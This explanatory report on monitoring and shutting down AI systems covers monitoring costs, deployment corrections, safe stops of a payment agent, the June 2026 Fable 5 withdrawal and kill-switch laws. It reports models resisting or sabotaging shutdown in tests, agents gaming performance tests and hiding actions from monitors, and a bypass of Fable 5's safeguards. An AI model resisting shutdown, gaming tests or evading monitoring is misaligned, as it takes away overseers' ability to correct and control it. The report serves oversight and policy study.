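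The illustrative task can also be used to compare the cost of watching AI with the cost of watching a person. The comparison assumes that a human worker gets 5% of tasks wrong on the first attempt and that a supervisor checks one task in 20. It also assumes that the software monitor costs 50 cents per task, about a quarter of the cost of the AI run, like the stronger monitors priced earlier. The monitor flags 60% of the AI's wrong results and 5% of its right ones, and a person checks everything it flags.

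An asterisk marks each assumed figure. The others follow from them by arithmetic.

| Per task | Human worker with supervisor | AI with software monitor | AI with human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $100* | $2* | $2* |
| Errors in first attempts | 5%* | 10%* | 10%* |
| Software monitoring | none* | $0.50* | none* |
| Share that a person checks | 5%* | 10.5% | 100%* |
| Those checks, at $40* each | $2.00 | $4.20 | $40.00 |
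| Redoing the errors found, at $100* each | $0.25 | $6.00 | $10.00 |
| **Total before losses** | **$102.25** | **$12.70** | **$52.00** |
| Errors that remain | 4.75% | 4% | 0% |
| Total if a missed error costs $500* | $126.00 | $32.70 | $52.00 |
| Total if a missed error costs $5,000* | $339.75 | $212.70 | $52.00 |

The human worker is the cheapest to monitor, at $2 per task, compared with $4.70 for AI with a software monitor and $40 for AI with a human reviewer. The supervisor can check only one task in 20 because the threat of dismissal encourages the worker to be careful with the other 19. But employing the worker costs so much that the total is still the highest in every row.

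The software accounts for 50 cents of the $4.70, and the other $4.20 pays the person who checks what it flags. The firm would therefore save more by reducing false alarms than by switching to a cheaper model.

With these figures, leaving the AI unchecked is cheapest if a missed error costs less than about $180. The software monitor is cheapest between about $180 and $980, and a full human check is cheapest above that. If a missed error costs $5,000, the firm would want a full check of its human worker too. The worker and the check together would cost $145 per task, still almost three times as much as AI with a reviewer.

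Two assumptions are especially doubtful. The monitor might have the same weaknesses as the AI and flag only 20% of its errors, in which case it would be the cheapest choice only for losses between about $255 and $560. The human reviewer might also miss errors, as the participants in the browser studies did. If she caught 80% of them, the cost of using AI with a human reviewer would rise from $52 to $150 per task at a loss of $5,000.

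The table leaves out the cost of building the monitor and any delay while people check. It also assigns the same cost to every missed error, but a firm could send its riskiest tasks to the reviewer and leave the rest to software.

### Whether firms buy enough checking

A firm that bears the whole loss from a missed error has good reason to pay for the right amount of checking, but firms often bear only part of the loss. If an error in the illustrative task does $3,000 of damage and the firm pays only 10% of that, a check costs the firm $50 and saves it an expected $30. The firm therefore skips a check that would have prevented an average of $300 in damage.

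Catalini and colleagues add that checking produces tools and knowledge about safety that other firms can use. Each firm pays for all of its own checking but receives only part of the benefit, so firms check too little overall. Buyers may also be unable to tell which work has been checked, in which case the cheaper unchecked work drives out the rest. Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and requirements to keep audit trails, which would give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

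This argument is weaker where a firm's errors mainly hurt the firm itself. A software company that ships a bad change has to fix its own product and may lose customers, so cutting human review is not necessarily reckless.

More checking might also do less good than it appears to from inside one firm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which AI agents divide their computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. Each agent values both its firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task.

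Market prices partly discourage this diversion. When agents divert more computing power, they do less useful work, so firms want fewer human workers to complement it. Wages then fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable and gives the agents more reason to do it. But diversion also raises the risk of an accident that destroys part of every firm's output. Such an accident would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes diversion more attractive.

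Pinter then lets firms pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert. If every firm does so, agents do more useful work, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the effect. Spending more on verification while keeping the same amount of AI therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off. People can be better off if firms together move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because this reduces the shared risk without giving up useful production. A firm has little reason to do this alone, since it would bear the full cost and barely change a risk that all firms share.

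These results depend on AI agents caring about profit and responding to wages, an assumption similar to the one in Ray's model of agent teams. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. The AI models' central answers implied little diversion, but their adverse scenarios implied much larger losses. These answers help make the assumptions explicit, but they don't measure how agents behave.

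Bodkin and colleagues found that people wrote fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. They propose a more direct way to make AI developers invest in human checking. Independent auditors would select a piece of a developer's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work on that piece would stop until somebody did.

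Auditing a sample could work well here because employees, unlike AI agents, have reason to prepare for an audit that might never happen. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But this kind of audit tests whether people understand the work, and a team can understand a design well and still overlook a fault in it.

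## What shutting down an AI system involves

A full shutdown is the strongest response when a check finds a serious fault in an AI system, but there are several milder ones. Even a full shutdown can leave damage behind if it comes at the wrong moment.

### From blocking one user to destroying the model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five classes of action a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release: restricting users, limiting how often they can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. Shutdown includes both taking the model off the market, which the developer can reverse, and permanently destroying it. Like other controls on hosted access, all five mostly fail for open-weight models.

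The table splits shutdown into its two forms and adds a return to an earlier model. Most of the cases come from Perez.

| Measure | Effect on the refund agent | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | One shop or customer loses access | Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts in 2025 |
| Limit the rate | The agent can handle only so many requests an hour | AI companies routinely cap use per account |
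| Remove a capability or tool | The agent can look up orders but not pay refunds | Tesla restricted its Autosteer feature by software update in 2023 |
| Bar a use | The AI company forbids using the model for payments | Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, agreed in 2024 not to use facial recognition in its shops for five years |
| Return to an earlier model | The previous version takes over | Anthropic rolled back the training of Mythos Preview in February 2026, though this was a step in development |
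| Withdraw the service | The agent has no model to call | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026 |
| Destroy the weights | Nobody can bring the model back, unless a copy survives | Rite Aid also had to delete models built from the images it had collected |

Rate limits affect agents more than people. A cap of 20 calls an hour doesn't affect a person who asks ten questions an hour, but an agent that calls the model 50 times per task would need two and a half hours to finish one. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some users then run agents to destabilise a small country's government, so the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

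Most of a service can keep running when one feature is removed. Tesla issued an update as part of a recall of about two million cars, none of which had to be taken off the road.

Returning to an earlier model also keeps the service running, but it can bring back faults that the newer model had fixed, and it may take time. According to Perez, Microsoft asks developers in its internal AI standard to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every place where the system runs.

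Destroying a model makes sense when the model itself is the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, a photo app, had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the software it had built from them, so in 2021 the commission ordered it to delete the models too. But the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. A model's weights are easy to copy, and an outsider can't readily confirm that every copy is gone. Destroying the weights also removes evidence that an investigator might need.

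Developers have to prepare for any of these measures. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing them into customer contracts, so that customers can't treat a sudden restriction as a broken promise. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need thresholds for applying the measures, along with continuous logging and monitoring.

### Why a stopped system may not be safe

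A halted system is in a safe state if it leaves no dangerous or half-finished action behind. The EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but does not define the term. Perez compares how people stop older technologies and distinguishes four paradigms of interruption: the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI.

**The escalator** is the simplest example. The danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and a stationary escalator can be used as a staircase. But a sudden stop can make riders fall, so some escalators slow gradually for ordinary stops. People may also fail to use the button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later.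 The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

A process plant, such as a refinery, holds material that may be hot, pressurized or still reacting. Cutting the power at once could cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with automatic equipment as backup. This equipment is commonly designed to move the plant towards its safe state if it loses power or its control signal.

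Stopping a train also requires coordination, because a stopped train endangers the one behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to walk back three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. Today, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

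Passengers also need to know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They noticed little response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

A clear example of an unsafe stop also comes from a railway. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running engine. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off the engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Although the train had been stationary for hours, shutting off the engine left it in an unsafe state.

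Shutting down an AI agent can be difficult in several ways at once. Its parts may need to stop in a particular order, and multiple companies may have to coordinate the shutdown. Messages and payments it has already sent remain in other people's systems. The agent might also act to avoid being stopped.

### A payment halted halfway

Suppose the shop has a second agent that pays its suppliers, and this agent is paying an invoice for $5,000. It marks the invoice "in progress", sends the payment instruction, receives confirmation, marks the invoice "paid" and e-mails the supplier. What remains to be done depends on when the agent stops:

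| Last step before the halt | Money | Shop's record | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the invoice "in progress" | Not sent | In progress | Pay the invoice |
| Sends the instruction | Probably sent | In progress | Ask the payment company |
| Receives confirmation | Sent | In progress | Correct the record |
| Marks the invoice "paid" | Sent | Paid | Tell the supplier |

The shop's record is the same in the first three rows, although the money has moved in two of them. If an employee assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the supplier gets $10,000. A unique reference number for each payment reduces this risk, because the payment company can reject a repeat.

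Standards for industrial machinery distinguish an immediate stop, which cuts the power at once, from a controlled stop, which brings the machine to rest before cutting the power. An immediate stop of the payment agent would end its program at whatever step it had reached. A controlled stop might go like this:

1. The program refuses new payments and cancels any that it has scheduled for later.
2. Ordinary software asks the payment company about the payment in progress, then cancels it or lets it finish.
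3. The software corrects the shop's records.
4. It saves the log somewhere the agent can't change it.
5. The shop cancels the agent's payment key and ends the program.

The order matters because if the shop cancelled the key first, the software might be unable to look up or cancel the unfinished payment. A second key that allows only those two actions would avoid the problem.

A controlled stop takes longer, which is dangerous if the agent keeps working in the meantime, so the shop should block new actions immediately and clean up afterwards. Suppose the agent is sending $5,000 to a fraudster every ten seconds, and the procedure takes two minutes. Blocking new payments at the start would put only the payment in progress at risk, whereas the shop would lose another $60,000 if the program blocked them only at the end.

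This works only if the shop still controls the program. If the agent might have altered it, the shop should have the payment company cancel the key at once, even though the shop will then have to sort out the records by hand.

Perez proposes that the law require a delay before some actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable. In the fraud example, if the payment company held each transfer for an hour and the shop noticed after 30 minutes, the shop could still cancel all 180 payments, worth $900,000. But honest suppliers would also wait an hour for their money, so Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them.

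### Why a stop should not depend on the model

No step in the controlled stop requires the model to do anything. Like the shop's spending limit, the steps work whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction such as "stop when told to" works only if the model follows it.

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but the tests were contrived and do not show how often this would happen in normal use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building ways to stop their systems in an emergency, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade shutdown.

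It is hard to design an agent that always accepts a stop command. If an agent earns points for completing tasks and loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command, it still gains by ignoring the command to finish a task worth 1,001 points. Perez cites a proof that no finite penalty can rule this out in general, so the designer has to rank the stop command above every other goal. Even then, the design works only if the systems around the agent can handle the move to a safe state.

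An agent can also shut down too readily. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give away its administrator privileges. A separate system should therefore check who is giving the order and whether they have the authority to do so.

The stop mechanism also needs protection. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer might likewise gain access to the software meant to stop it, so that software should run on a machine and an account that the agent can't use.

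### What a stop costs

When an AI company withdraws a model, every firm that relies on it has to find a substitute, do the work by hand or wait. If 10,000 firms each lost $500 a day for three days, the total would be $15 million. O'Brien and colleagues warn that customers' dependence can make a company reluctant to restrict a model. The company may also lose income, face lawsuits, damage its reputation and lose customers to a less careful competitor.

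How much a shutdown disrupts customers depends on whether they have a fallback. If the shop handles 30,000 refunds a month and each takes an employee three minutes, replacing the agent requires about 50 hours of work a day. That is work for six or seven people, whom the shop may have let go when it bought the agent. The shop could switch to another company's model, unless that model has the same fault or the authorities have stopped it too.

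Failure is more serious in a hospital or a water company. Perez finds that existing US rules on emergency planning do not require such institutions to be able to operate without AI. He proposes requiring them to maintain a minimum capacity without it, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. Keeping people and equipment ready would cost money every year, even if nobody ever stopped the AI system.

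A wrongful stop causes the same disruption as a justified one, without the benefit. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An AI service that anyone could halt by making an accusation would be open to the same abuse, and a competitor or a criminal might have more to gain than a prankster on a train.

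Some losses continue after a shutdown ends. The US government suspended deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and one study that Perez cites estimates that the region lost about 60,000 jobs. The effects of the suspension are hard to separate from those of the spill, but a temporary halt can drive away business that does not quickly return.

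Measures milder than a full shutdown do less harm, but they have to be prepared in advance. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsors a bill on AI kill switches, complains that in June 2026 the US government had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that a system causes serious harm if it keeps running, *H* the size of that harm and *S* the cost of stopping. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so a simple rule is to stop if

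*p* × *H* > *S*.

If stopping costs $15 million and the harm would be $2 billion, the threshold probability of harm for stopping is 15 million / 2 billion, or 0.75%. At that probability, about 132 of every 133 stops would turn out to be unnecessary. A company or regulator that followed the rule correctly would therefore often look foolish afterwards, and might become too slow to stop the next time.

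The 0.75% threshold applies only if stopping the system prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, because copies keep running or the agent has already sent its instructions, the threshold doubles to 1.5%. Even if stopping would prevent all the harm, a company that would bear the full cost of stopping but only a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability reached 7.5%.

The choice is also rarely between a full stop and nothing. Suppose the company could instead remove one tool, at a cost of $1 million, and so prevent 80% of the expected harm. The table gives the total expected cost of each option:

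| Chance of harm | Do nothing | Remove the tool | Stop completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1 million | $1.2 million | $15 million |
| 0.5% | $10 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| 2% | $40 million | $9 million | $15 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $41 million | $15 million |

Removing the tool is the cheapest option between about 0.06% and 3.5%. With this milder measure available, the company should therefore act much sooner but shut down completely much later.

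A brief pause can make sense while staff investigate, even if the evidence does not yet justify a long one. If the $15 million cost builds up evenly over three days, a one-hour pause costs about $208,000. That is worth paying if the chance of a $2 billion harm during that hour is more than about 1 in 9,600.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate. If one expert puts it at 0.1% and another at 5%, the simple rule gives opposite answers, and there may be no past cases to show who is right. *H* is also hard to express in money when people could die. Even with good numbers, the rule treats a certain loss of $15 million as equal to a 0.75% chance of losing $2 billion. A society might reasonably pay more than $15 million to avoid that risk if it could not recover from the disaster.

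### How often people have stopped harmful AI

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm involving AI. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his method and analysed the other 1,400. Two language models from different companies, Claude and Codex, read the reports and independently classified every incident. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, judging some himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

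In 972 of these cases (80%), the system was not stopped. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government orders, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or other infrastructure providers. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off built into the system, which most people would call a kill switch.

The 80% does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail, because Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping centre ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop. The database also contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news.

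Perez then asked what would have made a stop possible. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. He classified the gap in the other 632 as legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and as technical if the means had yet to be built. One legal gap involved COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. US courts kept using it despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias, and no institution had a clear role in suspending it. One technical gap involved a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky.

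| | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Overall, 80% of the gaps were legal, but most of the gaps for physical harm and for agents were technical. New legal powers alone would therefore do little in many of the cases where stopping a system quickly matters most, because nobody would have the means to carry out an order to stop it.

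The 80% legal share depends heavily on one decision. Perez had the models classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because he judged that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical gaps instead would lower the legal share to 41%. Perez acknowledges that a reader could classify many of them differently, since software can't reliably screen out such content in advance.

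The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the differences, the models' classifications matched for 80% of the incidents on what had stopped the system, but for only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases where they had matched, and changed five. None of the 1,213 incidents counts as impossible to stop, partly because "possible" includes technology that did not exist at the time.

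People or built-in controls stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving agents, compared with 18% of those involving other systems. Perez is cautious about this difference because the two models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was. Only two incidents involved a system he classified as resisting a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

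The study offers little evidence about software agents like the shop's, because only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involving agents concerned software agents, while 15 concerned vehicles and 8 concerned robots. A payment agent may be easier to stop than a moving car because someone can cancel its key, but six cases are too few to tell.

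## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

The ability to stop an AI system and the authority to stop it often belong to different people. The payment company can cancel the refund agent's key in seconds, but its contract with the shop may not let it do so on suspicion alone. A consumer regulator may have the right to order the payments stopped but can't cancel the key itself. The customer who first notices the fraud has neither the ability nor the authority to stop the agent.

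Perez divides the problem into four questions:

- What can people stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and who may object?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop?

Anyone who sees a danger on an escalator may press the stop button. Oil refineries show why what evidence is sufficient for a shutdown is a separate question from whose knowledge counts. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. A worker who smells gas therefore has knowledge that counts but cannot order a shutdown. A pressure reading above a fixed limit is sufficient evidence no matter who reads the gauge.

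### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about three of the four questions. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

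The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

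An internet address may show where a user is, but not her nationality, and Americans abroad were still entitled to use the models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone.

The government was worried about one thing the model could do, but it used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. This made the stop much broader than the concern behind it.

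#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) raised four main objections:

- The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.
- The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.
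- Every model on the market has narrow bypasses, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.
- The government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

The second objection is the easiest to test. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, one of its own and two from rivals, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the attack code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a product to defend, and the government has published no finding to compare them with. Officials may also have feared a method that worked on minor flaws could be extended to serious ones, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model.

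The third objection is stronger. If one narrow bypass is enough to justify shutting down a model, the government can shut down any model it likes, because testers will find such a bypass in all of them.

#### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model. The government then approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order.

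Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards, because its users were a short list of known organisations and the government could decide who got access. The decision on Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter. If its experts thought well of the old safeguards too, the department could have asked them before it acted, unless it believed it had no time. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

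Here are the answers to the four questions in this case:

| Question | Answer in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| What could people stop? | Access to two hosted models, quickly, but only for everyone at once |
| Who could stop it? | Anthropic had the means. The Commerce Department claimed the authority under export controls, without publishing the order or its legal basis |
| What evidence was enough? | One report of a bypass. No published standard said how serious a bypass had to be |
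| Whose knowledge counted? | At first, that of Amazon's researchers and the officials who read their report. Anthropic's tests counted only in the talks that followed |

The government had no dedicated power to use instead. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, but Perez finds that it gives nobody the power to halt a deployed model and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed under protest, although its agreement with the government was only voluntary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the relationship between Anthropic and the administration after the standoff a fragile truce.

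The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls could make a similar order less disruptive, because a company could comply without cutting off everyone. However, the company would have to collect identity documents even from people who use the system only for everyday tasks, such as getting help with an essay.

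Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are also drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. It uses four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. A shared scale would give governments a standard for deciding when to act, though the companies drafting it include some that might face shutdown orders.

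### What the European Union can stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the operator's human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. No public authority may press the button or order anyone else to. Like the operator's duties, Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Public authorities have other powers, which mainly concern whether a product may stay on the market:

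| Situation | Who acts | What the authority can require |
|---|---|---|
| A system breaks the Act's rules | National regulator | Correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days, and a ban if the company does nothing |
| A high-risk system obeys the rules but is still dangerous | National regulator | All appropriate measures to remove the danger |
| A general-purpose model, such as the one behind the refund agent | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

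These powers can be applied to a system that is already running, because the Act defines "recall" to include disabling the use of a system. The Commission has been able to use its power over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. A developer that disobeys the Commission faces the same maximum fine as a large firm that breaks the operator's duties under Article 26. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

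Perez objects that the Act tells companies whom to inform but not how to carry out a stop together. An operator must report a suspension, and a developer that corrects a system must tell its distributors and customers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The developer has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in certain especially serious cases.

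Those periods suit slow harms better than fast ones. If a hiring system has rejected qualified people for a year, another 15 working days adds little to the damage, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July finished in under three days.

The duty to act can also pass to a company that does not run the model. Under the Act, a firm that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its "provider", even though the company that trained the model may still run it. The original company must then give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this help to proving that the system follows the rules and does not mention help with a shutdown.

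### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korean law grants a more direct power. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

This answers the second and third questions clearly, but not the first. The science minister can recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown mechanism, but they don't have to, so an agency could order a company to use a mechanism that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no body is responsible for preparing to use it.

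A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. It requires companies to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and after an investigation the minister may order a company to end a violation. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

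| Law | Who can act | What makes them act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer, operator, developer, regulators, Commission | Mostly a risk or a broken rule |
| Korea, Informatization Act | Any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI Act (2026) | Science minister | A violation, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, AI Law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
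| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Provider, then regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct it |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Provider, then regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Developer, then public lawyers | A licensee disables the labels that mark AI-made content |

Only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping the system itself while it runs. The others suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it, so the same system may keep running elsewhere. The Vietnamese law comes closest to fully dividing responsibility, because companies must suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and state agencies can require them to do so if necessary.

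The company policies in the survey cover even less. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise in certain cases to delay or withhold development or release, but their frameworks do not cover halting a model already running. No instrument in force provides for stopping an agent at several places at once, and none specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

The survey probably understates governments' powers. Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, which contain some of the strongest powers. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The total of forty also includes statements of principle that were never meant to give anyone powers, so "seven of forty" is not a success rate. More seriously, laws on particular activities often do not cover a general-purpose agent, which may handle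 both payments and e-mail.

### The federal bill

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, on what, and when. The most detailed federal proposal answers those questions, though some of its answers are debatable.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The Turkish news agency Anadolu describes how the bill would work.

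The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text from Ted Lieu's office, would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply only if a company runs the system, offers it to outside users over the internet and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

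The homeland security secretary could act after a "covered incident". These incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count.

Any order would have to be proportionate. The secretary could start by limiting access, reducing computing power or disabling one capability, and go as far as a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order, keep the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. The government would have no shutdown switch of its own, but it could inspect the company afterwards.

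The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court in Washington. The restrictions would stay in force in the meantime.

Graduated orders address the main fault of the June directive. The government could have told Anthropic to block one kind of request and left the rest of Fable 5 running. Training the new classifier took about two weeks, but Anthropic might have covered those weeks by blocking a wider range of security work.

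The triggers fit the events of 2026 less well. Lieu cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind, but the reported triggers cover AI that escapes its developer's control. In June, people had instead found a way to make a model help them with something its developer meant to block. The July attack on Hugging Face looks much closer to what the triggers cover, but it began in a test, and Anadolu notes that the emergency powers generally apply outside controlled testing. OpenAI could argue that the test exempted it, though the state could reply that the agents had left the test when they reached the open internet.

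The bill would also not cover a company that publishes its weights and offers no hosted service. This gap is partly realistic, since such a company could not switch off other people's copies.

Ignoring an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a system that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The largest companies could afford to disobey for a while, although few would want to do so openly.

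In early October the bill was still before a House subcommittee. Two other federal bills are called AI Emergency Button and Stop Rogue AI.

### California's order and report

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

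Two years later, on September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and prepare a kill switch. He then appointed four advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and they considered whether to place independent evaluators inside AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

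The state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

- The state, and not the companies, should set basic safety standards.
- Independent bodies should test models during training, development and use.
- Companies should have verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
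- The state should be able to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

These recommendations give the state no new power yet, but they would fill a gap in current California law. Developers must already report certain critical incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But Perez points out that the law gives the office receiving the reports no authority to stop anything.

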